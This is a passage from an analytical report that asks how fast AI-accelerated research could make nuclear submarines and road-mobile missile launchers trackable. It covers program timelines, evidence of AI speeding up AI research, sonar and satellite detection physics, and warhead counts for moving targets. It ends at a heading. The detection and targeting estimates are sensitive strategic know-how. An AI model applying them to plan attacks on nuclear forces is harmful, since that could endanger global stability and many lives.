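*f* should be treated with caution because it is a share of time, while the company accounts that Pimpale uses give shares of money. Automating accounting and legal work may not bring the launch date closer, because that work happens at the same time as welding. Some of the research money also pays for propellant, test facilities and hardware. Pimpale himself leaves running experiments to human engineers, and says AI's abilities are much less developed in electrical and mechanical engineering than in software.

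The threefold speed-up is also an average, and one step that is hard to shorten can keep the whole program from reaching it. If validation still takes a full year and the other physical steps run three times faster, the program takes 2.7 years. Even if those other steps took no time, the program would still take a year.

People who expect a large speed-up can point to several possible sources. A better design needs fewer trials. An attacker with unlimited engineers could test a hundred prototypes at once in different seas, while a navy today might test them one after another. It could order machine tools before finishing the design and let AI adapt the design to the tools. Robots, which factories in the AI 2027 scenario produce by the million, could work through the night. Much of the time in a real program is spent waiting for decisions, contracts and corrections, which AI could speed up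 more easily than physical construction.

### Fast and slow programs

Past programs give some idea of what is possible without AI.

| Program | Start | First result | Large numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris, the first American submarine-launched ballistic missile | Approved December 1956 | First patrol, November 1960 | 41 submarines by 1967 |
| Starlink, SpaceX's internet satellites | Announced January 2015 | First 60 launched, May 2019 | About 7,000 in orbit by early 2025 |
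| Columbia, the next American missile submarine | Formal acquisition began January 2011 | First patrol planned for about 2031 | Twelve submarines in the early 2040s |
| Sentinel, the next American land-based missile | Development contract, September 2020 | Planned for 2029, since delayed by several years | Planned for the mid-2030s, also delayed |

Polaris went from approval to its first patrol in just under four years. The Navy managed this partly by accepting a missile with a range of 1,200 nautical miles when it had wanted 1,500, and by lengthening an attack submarine already under construction instead of designing a new one.

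The rush to build Polaris led to a fault that took years to discover. In the mid-1960s, weapons engineers found that a defective safety device would probably have stopped many warheads of one Polaris version from exploding. The missiles still deterred the Soviet Union, which didn't know about the fault and had to fear the ones that worked. But an attacker that tried a splendid first strike with a hidden fault of that kind would have started a nuclear war and lost its own cities.

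Starlink is the closest precedent for the satellite fleets that Pimpale describes. SpaceX already had a reusable rocket when it launched the first batch, and it designed, built and launched the satellites itself. It could tolerate failures because customers could connect through another satellite when one died, and nobody was trying to hide from the satellites or shoot them down. Even with these advantages, SpaceX took almost six years after that first launch to reach about 7,000 satellites, while the orbital defense in Pimpale's estimate would need 100,000 interceptors.

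Columbia and Sentinel are more typical of recent American nuclear programs. In April 2024 a Navy review found that the first Columbia submarine was running 12 to 16 months late, mainly because suppliers were late with its bow section and turbine generators. In July 2024 the Pentagon put Sentinel's cost at about $141 billion, 81% more than it had estimated in 2020. Most of the increase came from the launch facilities and the work of converting the old ones, and relatively little from the missile. Faster engineers might have spotted these problems earlier, but they could not have done the construction work.

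A threefold speed-up seems quite achievable for an ordinary program. Polaris reached its first patrol in a fifth of the time that Columbia needs, with the slide rules and early computers of the 1950s. A superpower that was frightened or ambitious enough could save a lot of time just by treating the program as an emergency. But Polaris and Starlink had already cut out most of the waiting, and both still took about four years to produce a first result and about ten to produce large numbers. If the ordinary pace is already an emergency pace, a date one or two years after superintelligence would require tripling it, and neither case offers a precedent for that.

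Wartime factories are the usual example of rapid industrial conversion, and AI 2027 assumes that the factories in its scenario could convert five times as fast. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in the spring of 1941 and was producing about one bomber an hour by 1944. At five times that speed, it would have reached that rate in about seven months. Another company had already designed and flown the bomber, so Ford's three years did not include research, design or the first trials.

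Politics can also slow physical work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from *The Economist* showing that at least 20 American data center projects collapsed because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. A government could override such opposition for a weapons program, but factories and launch sites would be harder to keep secret than software, and a rival would have more time to respond.

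### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

By late 2026 there was fairly good evidence that AI was speeding up research in one field, AI itself. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

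The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, according to Lorica. Outsiders also cannot check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

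Anthropic's own judgment changed over the year. In July it reported that its Claude Opus 5 model did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that the threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI to be a plausible cause. In early November the company wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*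 (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* measures how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the share they completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, though people remain central to the work.

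All this supports the first half of the late-2020s view. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks METR's result puts reality several months ahead of that scenario. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the scenario's figure covers only better algorithms, while METR measured the models' overall scores. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, which would be late 2027, close to the scenario's date.

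### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, work out when AI progress would compound. Better algorithms make better models, which help researchers find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three numbers: how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, how much research effort rises when models improve, and how much models improve when algorithms do. If the product is greater than one, progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips.

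The estimates are about 1 for the first number and about 6.5 for the third, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, would therefore have to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. After Anthropic's models had gained 16 points, its engineers reported being four times as productive with AI, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so 9% is probably too high as well. At 15% per point, the same 16 points would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive.

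They also think the return is rising, and later reports fit that. By the time of METR's study, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before, according to The Indian Express. If these estimates are accurate, the doubling would meet the 15% condition if the newer model scored no more than about five points higher. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and research depends on more than staff productivity.

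Two of the paper's authors wrote in a July note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with a simulation in which fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. In the simulation, bottlenecks don't prevent this growth if automation spreads fast enough. Six years is short for an economy, but it is three times as long as AI 2027 allows between superintelligence and its new weapons.

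### Software research is not weapons production

A software experiment can finish in hours, and another program can often score the result. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" abilities, which improve AI research itself, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. They expect narrow abilities to accelerate first, in fields such as software and mathematics where answers are easy to check, and think progress could stay slow in messier fields. Submarine detection is an extreme case of a messy problem, because a search team may never learn whether it missed a submarine.

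Even within software, the gains are uneven. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Gains are also smaller for a whole job than for a single task. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but coding is only part of research, and a July note by METR (2026) concluded only that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive. The gains would be smaller still for turning a finished design into a thousand working drones.

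If AI doubled the speed of all research and design in the hypothetical ten-year program, the program would still take eight years. The 2026 evidence gives good reason to expect this speedup, *s*, to grow far beyond two. But it provides almost no information about how fast anyone can build a factory or test a sensor in the Barents Sea, and those steps determine whether the program takes six years or two.

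Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that physicists at Los Alamos who thought twice as fast would not have halved the time it took to build the atomic bomb. He uses the comparison to argue that AI must be speeding up research work by much more than double, since computing power and data also limit progress. The comparison applies even better to weapons, because the Manhattan Project spent more than 80% of its money on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium, and about 4% on Los Alamos.

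## Submarines: how long wide-area undersea surveillance would take

To track a rival's missile submarines, a country would have to spread sensors across millions of square kilometers of sea. The size of that network, and so the time it takes to build, depends mostly on how far away each sensor can detect a submarine. That range can be only a few kilometers for a quiet submarine moving slowly.

### Sonar

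*Passive sonar* means listening. Underwater microphones, or hydrophones, pick up the sound of a submarine's machinery and propeller. They make no noise themselves, so the searcher stays hidden, but they usually give only the direction of a sound and not its distance. Engineers use the sonar equation to work out whether they can hear a submarine:

SE = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT

Each term is in decibels, and a change of 10 decibels is a tenfold change in power. SL is the loudness of the submarine, TL the sound lost on the way to the hydrophones, and NL the background noise. AG, the array gain, is the improvement from combining many hydrophones. DT is how far the signal must exceed the noise before the computer reports a contact. If SE, the signal excess, is above zero, the searcher will probably detect the submarine.

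If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its power falls with the square of the distance. Making a submarine 10 decibels quieter cuts the detection range to about a third, and 20 decibels cuts it to a tenth. Extra background noise has the same effect. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reports that noise in the Barents Sea has been rising by about 10 decibels a decade as shipping grows. In the deep South China Sea, noise can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Near Hainan, a small change in direction can alter the amount of sound lost along the way by 20 to 30 decibels. He thinks variations like these can reduce detection range more than decades of work on quieter submarines.

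He also reproduces Chinese naval researchers' estimates of how far away American systems could hear a Chinese submarine in the Miyako Strait, between the East China Sea and the Pacific.

| Sensor | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Large array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

Missile submarines on patrol move slowly, so the middle column matters more. The strait is about 250 kilometers wide, so covering it would take two seabed arrays at the longest of these ranges and 25 at the shortest. Even 25 is manageable, which is why navies have long watched straits. But a submarine whose missiles can reach their targets from home waters doesn't need to pass through a strait.

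*Active sonar* sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. Because the sound must travel out and back, the echo weakens with roughly the fourth power of the distance, and doubling the range takes about 16 times the transmitted power. Pimpale puts the range of low-frequency active sonar at roughly 50 to 100 kilometers. If the range were 50 kilometers everywhere, about 640 transmitters could cover 5 million square kilometers at once, ignoring overlaps.

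Low-frequency active sonar may be the most credible way to watch a whole sea, but nobody could use it secretly, because a submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo. The defender could also jam or sink the transmitters, and the equipment is too big for a small drone. Higher-frequency sonar is more compact, but Stefanick cites typical ranges of only 3.5 to 5 kilometers for one such system in the Yellow Sea.

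### Magnetic fields, wakes, lasers and neutrinos

Stefanick says a sensor can detect the magnetic disturbance around a submarine's hull at about 1,000 meters. The disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor must be 1,000 times as sensitive to reach ten times as far. Pimpale cites a superconducting detector, developed in China in 2017, with a claimed range of 6 kilometers. Even if the claim is right, very sensitive instruments also pick up vibration, temperature drift and electromagnetic clutter, according to CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare*. Stefanick adds that decoys could easily fool such sensors. The electric field around a hull is even less useful for detection because natural noise hides it beyond some tens of meters.

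Satellite radar can be used to search for submarine wakes through cloud and at night. But a Chinese simulation that Stefanick quotes found that the chance of detection drops sharply when the submarine is deep or slow, or when the wind is strong. Pimpale thinks the United States and China could both have continuous radar coverage by 2030, and that the United States might secretly add radar to Starlink satellites. But even continuous coverage would not detect a submarine that leaves no trace on the surface.

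Lasers do better against slow submarines. Some colors of light pass through seawater well enough to reflect off a hull. Pimpale says this works down to about 200 meters and that China is working on reaching 500. Stefanick estimates that a satellite moving at 7 kilometers per second would need a laser of about 2 kilowatts firing about 2,000 pulses a second just to detect a submarine directly below it. Searching a wide strip of sea would take far more pulses and power.

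Clouds also block the light, and they cover between 50% and nearly 80% of the Taiwan Strait on average. Pimpale replies that an attacker can wait for good weather. But if ten submarines are far enough apart to have unrelated weather, and each is under clear sky half the time, all ten would be visible at once on only about one day in a thousand. The attacker's odds improve if the submarines share one sea, or if drones can follow each one after a single sighting.

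Pimpale's most speculative suggestion is to detect the neutrinos that a submarine's reactor emits in large numbers. These particles are hard to detect because they pass through almost anything. One of the largest detectors, in Japan, contains 50,000 tons of water. He is encouraged by a recent experiment that detected reactor neutrinos with a target of only 3 kilograms. But that detector was about 20 meters from the core of a commercial power plant. At 10 kilometers it would have received 250,000 times fewer neutrinos, and a submarine's reactor is much smaller. He also hopes a quantum effect could make detectors far more sensitive, though he acknowledges that nobody knows whether it is physically possible.

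In an MIT seminar, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez made rough calculations for most of these sensors. He concluded that quantum sensors and better hydrophones don't address what limits detection today, and that satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what is plausible in the foreseeable future.

### From a detection to an attack

An attacker that detects something must still identify it, follow it, and destroy it at the same moment as every other submarine.

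Identification is hard because the sea is full of other sources of noise, and the defender can add more. A Russian design bureau has advertised the Surrogat, an underwater drone that imitates a submarine and has a stated range of 1,400 kilometers. The imitation would work best in shallow water, which filters out the high frequencies that help a listener tell a recording from a real submarine.

A lone vessel trailing a submarine with passive sonar can measure the submarine's direction but not its distance. It can work out the distance by maneuvering, but only if it is faster than the submarine and stays quiet. American attack submarines were faster and quieter than Soviet ones, but Stefanick thinks they are very unlikely to regain those advantages against Russia or China. Several drones could compare directions instead, but they would have to communicate, which may reveal their positions.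 Stefanick thinks drones are unlikely to be able to trail submarines reliably and secretly over the next decade or two.

To destroy a submarine, an attacker needs to know its very recent position. Pimpale says a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy a submarine within 2.25 miles (about 3.6 kilometers). A submarine moving at 10 kilometers an hour takes about 20 minutes to travel that far. After an hour, it could be anywhere in an area of 314 square kilometers, which would take at least eight of these weapons to cover. After three hours, it would take about 70. An attacker that detected every submarine once a day would therefore still be unable to destroy the fleet.

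### What AI can add

Most sensor networks save bandwidth by processing recordings at each sensor and sending only a short report of any detection. Software could make use of much weaker signals by combining the raw recordings before checking for a detection. Adding up 100 readings of the same faint sound makes the signal 100 times larger, while random noise grows only about tenfold. AI could also learn which faint patterns matter, and could continually move thousands of vehicles to the areas where the presence of a submarine is most uncertain.

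Sending raw recordings requires cables or fast radio links, which the defender can cut or jam. The sea distorts sound differently along each path, so readings from distant sensors may not combine well. In the sonar equation, the searcher's AI improves only the array gain and the detection threshold. A large gain of 10 decibels would roughly triple the detection range, but in the Barents Sea it would offset only about one decade of growing ship noise.

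Software can't recover sound that never reached a hydrophone. Stefanick describes another limit, which affects programs that join separate detections into tracks. Past a certain density of false alarms, such a program can lose its target even with unlimited computing power, because too many false tracks fit the data equally well. More or better sensors might solve this, but someone would have to build them first.

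Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, finds that AI-assisted passive sonar is the only new technology in the debate that can improve detection, and calls the advances "evolutionary rather than revolutionary." His judgment about the algorithms draws on unclassified research, and far more capable AI might write much better algorithms than any published so far. Such AI is less likely to overcome his objections to lasers and satellites, which concern the physics of light and water more than software.

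### Testing the few thousand drones

A standard formula from search theory shows how far away each of the "perhaps a few thousand" undersea drones suggested by Kokotajlo and colleagues would need to detect a submarine. The chance of finding a submarine that moves unpredictably is

P = 1 − exp(−Wvt/A)

where *W* is the width of the strip that a searcher covers, *v* its speed, *t* the time and *A* the area. For a fleet, *v* is the speed of all the drones added together. Take 2,000 drones moving at 10 kilometers an hour through 5 million square kilometers, an area somewhat larger than the South China Sea.

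| Detection width | Chance of finding a given submarine in one day | Time for a 95% chance | Drones needed for a 95% chance in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 62% | 3 days | About 6,200 |
| 1 km | 9% | 31 days | About 62,000 |

The width is twice the range, so the top row assumes that each drone can detect a submarine 5 kilometers away. That is near the upper end of the Chinese estimates for a slow submarine, which were for an array towed behind a ship. At the lower end of those estimates, a range of 1 kilometer, the chance would be about 17%. AI that tripled this range would raise the chance to about 44%.

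These odds are for one submarine. If the drones had a 62% chance of finding each of ten submarines in a day, they would find all ten that day less than 1% of the time.

The formula assumes that the drones wander at random, so a well-organized fleet could do better. If 2,000 drones moved in close lines, each searching a path 10 kilometers wide, they could sweep the whole area in 25 hours, and a submarine would struggle to slip between them. Coordinating the drones this way is probably AI's best contribution to the search, but it requires every drone to detect submarines reliably at 5 kilometers in whatever water it is in, and to know where its neighbors are.

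Finding American submarines would be much harder, because they can patrol tens of millions of square kilometers. In an area of 50 million square kilometers, even the drones that search a 10-kilometer-wide path would have a 9% chance of finding a given submarine in a day.

The drones might not have to search, because submarines leave from a few known ports, where drones could wait and follow each one out. Nearly every submarine returns and leaves again over some months, so the attacker could eventually be following the whole fleet. With 2,000 drones, it would have 100 for each of 20 submarines. This makes "a few thousand" look much more reasonable, and Stefanick agrees that starting at the port removes most of the uncertainty of a search.

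But the defender has the most sensors in the waters outside a port and can use active sonar freely there, so it can search for the hunters too. If the defender would take ten days on average to find a particular hunter, and that hunter would take 30 days on average to find a submarine, there is a 75% chance that the defender finds the hunter first. A larger force of hunters is harder to keep secret. If each of 2,000 drones has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being discovered each day, the chance that the defender finds at least one on the first day is 86%.

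### Keeping the drones at work

Power is the next difficulty. A battery drone with the Surrogat's range of 1,400 kilometers, searching an area 500 kilometers from its support ship, would use 1,000 kilometers of that range traveling out and back. The remaining 400 kilometers would allow 40 hours of searching at 10 kilometers an hour. Keeping 2,000 drones searching at all times would require about 7,000 in total, even if recharging took no time. Diesel engines would give more range but are noisy. Pimpale suggests small nuclear reactors or generators that run on radioactive decay, which he thinks could take a year or more to develop.

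Following a submarine takes even more energy than searching for one. The energy a vehicle needs per kilometer rises with roughly the square of its speed. A missile submarine can accelerate to about 37 kilometers an hour, and a drone that kept up would use about 14 times as much energy per kilometer. Its range would shrink from 1,400 kilometers to about 100, and it would run out of energy in less than three hours. The submarine would make more noise at that speed, so another drone might hear it.

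Radio barely penetrates seawater, so drones that stay submerged have to communicate by sound. Sound takes more than a minute to travel 100 kilometers, carries little data, and may alert the defender. An attacker could avoid sending a final order by setting the time of the strike in advance. But if a drone lost track of the submarine it was trailing ten minutes before the strike, it might be unable to report this, and the other drones would attack anyway.

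The drones would also report false contacts. If each of the 2,000 drones checks for the sound of a submarine once a minute, the fleet makes 2.9 million checks a day. At one false alarm in 10,000 checks, it would report 288 false contacts a day. With ten submarines in the area and a 62% chance of finding each, it would find about six, so only about 2% of its contacts would be submarines. The operators could set a stricter threshold, but that would reduce the detection width and therefore the chance of finding each submarine. They could also send drones to investigate each contact, but that would take those drones away from the search.

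### How long real systems took

Countries have already built smaller versions of most of what an attacker would need.

| System | Start | First result | Larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOSUS, the American seabed listening network | Test array in the Bahamas, 1951 | First operational station, 1954 | First set of Atlantic stations complete in 1957; more added over three decades |
| Sea Hunter, an uncrewed surface vessel from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | 2010 | Launched 2016 | A second vessel in 2021 |
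| Orca, a very large American undersea drone | Design contracts, 2017 | First test vehicle delivered December 2023 | Five more ordered in 2019, running at least three years late by 2022 |
| Ghost Shark, a large Australian undersea drone | 2022 | First prototype, 2024 | Dozens ordered in 2025, for delivery over five years |
| China's seabed sensors | Fiber-optic listening array completed in 2010 | National network announced in 2017 | Five-year plan, which implied completion around 2022 |

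SOSUS took about six years to go from a test array to its first set of Atlantic stations. Conditions were unusually good because its targets were noisy, its cables ran to friendly shores, and sound in the deep Atlantic can travel hundreds of miles through a layer of water that traps it. The shallow seas near Russia and China lack that layer, and an attacker would have to lay its cables where the defender's navy could watch. Even in the Atlantic, SOSUS gave only a rough position, so aircraft or submarines had to go and find the target.

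DARPA designed Sea Hunter to trail quiet diesel submarines openly from the surface. The vessel later sailed from California to Hawaii and back with almost no human help, but there is no public record of it trailing a rival's submarine.

Ghost Shark is the best evidence for a fast schedule, since its first prototype took two years. But Australia ordered only dozens, and an attacker that wanted 2,000 drones of that size in three years would have to finish nearly two a day. Existing factories could not build them that fast, though the robot factories in AI 2027 easily could.

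Chinese state media put the cost of the national seabed network at more than 2 billion renminbi, or about $300 million, according to a report that Stefanick quotes. Most of the network is near China, in the South and East China Seas, where it can help China find intruding submarines and protect its own. In testimony to a congressional commission, *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) describes China's wider undersea expansion as arguably the most consequential since the Cold War. These projects support Stefanick's argument that sensors will protect a country's own missile submarines near home before they threaten other countries' submarines far away. A defender needs shorter cables, can repair its equipment, and doesn't have to hide it.

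### When the experts expect transparency

The best-known forecast that submarines will become easy to detect comes from the Australian National University. In *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues reasoned from scientific first principles about submarine detection in the 2050s. They expected new ways of hiding to matter much less than they did in the Cold War, lowering the probability of detection only from "very likely" to "likely."

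American intelligence agencies use "very likely" for probabilities of 80% to 95% and "likely" for 55% to 80%. If the Australian terms mean something similar, the forecast still leaves a substantial chance that submarines stay hidden. The forecast is also about detecting submarines, not tracking them continuously. A navy that could occasionally detect each submarine would make its rivals very nervous, but it might not be able to track them all.

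Cote (2019), in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?*, considers the fear of transparent oceans unfounded, at least for the United States. He argues that whether submarines can stay hidden depends on whose they are, who is looking for them, and where. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Cote asked whether the United States should pay for a new generation of submarines, while the Australian authors asked what science might allow 30 years later. But those submarines will still be in service in the 2050s, so Cote and the Australian authors would disagree about whether they will stay hidden until they retire.

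Recent assessments still disagree. armedforces.press (2025) reports a prediction that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s because of new kinds of sensors and AI that combines their data. Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that thousands of uncrewed vessels could one day expose American missile submarines. The more technical studies, by Stefanick and Sanchez, are more skeptical. Because they analyze particular sensors and their ranges, they are better evidence about known technology than about sensors not yet invented.

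| Who | Coverage of one region | Coverage of whole oceans |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Implied by the drones, late 2028 to 2029 | No date |
| Pimpale | 2034 to 2042 | The same, if satellites can detect deep submarines |
| Prediction repeated by armedforces.press | 2030s | 2030s |
| Bradbury and colleagues | No separate date | 2050s |
| Stefanick | Reliable tracking unlikely before about 2045 | The same |
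| Sanchez | A threat to submarines is "highly unlikely" in the coming decades | The same |

Pimpale's dates in this table add his two to four years of construction to an AI lead gained between 2032 and 2038.

Wide-area surveillance of a single region seems plausible in the early 2030s at the earliest. If superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027 and surveillance then takes Pimpale's two to four years, it would be in place between late 2029 and late 2031. If work starts in 2028 and takes six years, as SOSUS did, it would be in place in 2034. Both estimates assume that the attacker soon has a drone that can detect a slow submarine at about 5 kilometers, or that it can operate hundreds of loud transmitters in waters the defender considers its own. Operating those transmitters in peacetime is implausible, and if the attacker deployed them only after fighting began, the defender's fleet would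 already be on alert.

The earliest date for ocean-wide detection with a reasonable argument behind it is about 2040. It comes from the thought experiment by Pruet and colleagues in which sensing research speeds up tenfold, and it depends on that research discovering a sensor that today's physics gives little reason to expect. Without the speedup, the best support for ocean-wide detection is the Australian forecast of the 2050s. Stefanick and Sanchez either doubt that submarines will be in danger even then or give no date at which they would be.

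States could start to doubt that their submarines can stay hidden before wide-area surveillance is possible. In The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology*, Sebastian Brixey-Williams defines a game-changer as a set of technologies that significantly reduces a state's confidence that its submarines can stay hidden most of the time. A few hundred drones outside a naval base might be enough for that, long before they could follow every submarine to sea.

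## Road-mobile missiles: how close satellites are to continuous tracking

A missile truck is much easier to detect than a submarine. It is about 20 meters long, drives in the open, and reflects both light and radar. Pimpale considers finding these trucks the easiest of the attacker's technical problems. But the attacker has to know where every truck will be when the warheads land, and a satellite image shows only where a truck was when the image was taken.

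A surprise attack in peacetime would catch most launchers in their garrisons, so tracking matters mainly once they disperse. They would disperse in a crisis, and might start doing so routinely if their government stopped trusting its submarines to survive.

### What each sensor misses

Optical satellites can photograph deep valleys from directly above, and radio jamming doesn't affect them. But they need daylight and a fairly clear sky, and Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that these conditions hold for only about 30% of all hours over land. Using a year of hourly weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, they found that all four were visible at once for 64 of 8,760 hours (0.7%). An attacker could wait for such an hour, as Pimpale suggests, but would lose sight of dispersed launchers when clouds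 or darkness returned.

*Synthetic aperture radar* (SAR) works at night and through cloud. The satellite sends out pulses as it moves along its orbit and combines the echoes, which gives as much detail as a far longer antenna would. Some commercial satellites can make out objects 25 centimeters across. However, a radar can cover a wide area coarsely or a small area in detail, but not both at once. It also looks sideways, so mountains cast radar shadows, and Pimpale says this is why many Russian and Chinese patrol routes run through mountains. The echoes are combined as if everything on the ground were still, so a moving truck tends to blur or appear in the wrong place, although newer software can partly correct this.

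*Ground moving target indication* (GMTI) is a radar method for detecting moving vehicles. A vehicle moving toward or away from the radar slightly changes the frequency of the echo. This change is hard to measure from orbit because the satellite moves at more than 7 kilometers a second, and a launcher driving at 60 km/h has about 0.2% of that speed. Even so, Fetter and Sankaran report that Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite has detected cars moving as slowly as 8 km/h. GMTI loses a launcher that stops, however, and can miss one driving at right angles to the radar beam. It also shows a vehicle only as a moving dot, which is little help in identifying the type of truck.

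An attacker would therefore combine the methods. According to The Cipher Brief, radar finds a suspicious object, and an optical satellite then identifies it as a launcher, a supply truck or a decoy. If the optical satellite can see the ground only 30% of the time, the attacker will often have to wait for this confirmation. According to a 2021 grant proposal published by the Stanton Foundation, scholars have overestimated space-based radar because they overlooked the limits of each of its modes.

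Satellites can also locate radio transmitters. This would help them find launchers whose crews used distinctive signals, but crews can switch to landlines or very short transmissions. Pimpale suggests using lasers to detect exhaust gases, but says that picking out a single truck from orbit would first require research to develop powerful enough lasers and sensitive enough detectors.

### Frequent looks and unbroken tracking

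The American company Planet has 21 SkySat satellites that can photograph a given target about six times a day, and it plans to raise this to as many as 30 times a day. Even 30 evenly spaced images would leave gaps of 48 minutes. Pimpale says radar satellites now pass over a given region about once every 30 minutes. Orbits are predictable, so a launcher crew can drive during the gaps and park under cover when a satellite is overhead.

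More satellites shorten the gaps between passes. If a satellite passed every two minutes, a launcher trying to stay hidden could move only about 2 kilometers at a time, and only where there was cover within that distance. This might keep the launcher in place without revealing its location.

Following a particular launcher is harder than frequently photographing its region. A satellite in low orbit can watch a given area for only a few minutes, and the next one must pick out the same truck from the traffic. If these handovers happened every five minutes, there would be 288 a day. At a 99.9% success rate per handover, the attacker would have a 75% chance of still following the right truck after a day. At 99%, the chance would be about 6%.

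With 20 launchers and the better success rate, the attacker would have a 0.3% chance of still following all of them after a day. It could pick up a lost launcher again at a garrison or another known site, so each track wouldn't have to last for weeks. But the attacker would have to be tracking every launcher at the moment of the attack.

### How far a launcher can get

If a launcher can drive in any direction at speed *v* for a time *t*, it could be anywhere within an area of

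A = π(vt)²

After a 30-minute delay, a launcher moving at 60 km/h could be up to 30 kilometers away, somewhere within an area of about 2,800 square kilometers. Doubling the delay quadruples the area. The last two columns of the table assume that one nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 5 kilometers, and they ignore overlaps between explosions.

| Delay | Possible area | Warheads needed if the launcher must stay on one road | Warheads needed if it can go anywhere |
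|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 sq km | 1 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 314 sq km | 2 | 4 |
| 20 minutes | 1,257 sq km | 4 | 16 |
| 30 minutes | 2,827 sq km | 6 | 36 |
| 60 minutes | 11,310 sq km | 12 | 144 |

These results are close to published estimates. In the RAND model described earlier, an attacker needed three warheads for a ten-minute delay. Fetter and Sankaran think an attacker would need from several to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to a single road, and at least several dozen if the launcher could use other roads or drive off-road. Real launchers cannot reach the whole circle, because roads bend and a heavy truck can't drive through a forest at 60 km/h. Even so, delay greatly increases the number of warheads an attacker needs. An attacker that needed 36 warheads for each of 50 launchers would use 1,800, more than the 1,550 that the New START treaty allowed the United States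 to deploy.

The delay runs from the last reliable sighting until the weapon arrives. It includes the time to process the image, decide to attack, send the order and fly to the target. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, according to Fetter and Sankaran, and cruise missiles could take hours. So even if a satellite network reported every position instantly, an attacker using today's ballistic missiles would still face at least the area in the 20-minute row.

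### Updating a weapon in flight

The attacker could remove much of this delay by sending the missile, while in flight, the launcher's new position. American nuclear missiles cannot receive such updates, and their warheads cannot maneuver after the missile releases them about ten minutes into the flight.

Suppose a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive. Without an update on the launcher's position, the attacker would need 25 warheads to destroy a launcher that can drive in any direction. An update just before release would reduce the remaining delay to 15 minutes and the number of warheads to nine. A single warhead would be enough only if it could receive a new position and change course in the last five minutes.

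The United States developed maneuvering warheads in the 1970s and put them on its Pershing II missiles in the 1980s, but it has never deployed them on long-range missiles. According to Fetter and Sankaran, such warheads can shift their course by hundreds of kilometers in the last minute of flight, far more than they would need to reach a moving truck. Communicating with the warhead in flight is harder, because an enemy might jam the link or even use it to divert the warhead. Concern about such interference has kept the United States from installing a link. Hot gas around a warhead re-entering the atmosphere can also block radio signals.

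An attacker that solved the tracking problem would therefore still need a great many warheads or a new kind of missile. Studies of satellite constellations that leave this out can easily give the wrong date.

### How many satellites it would take

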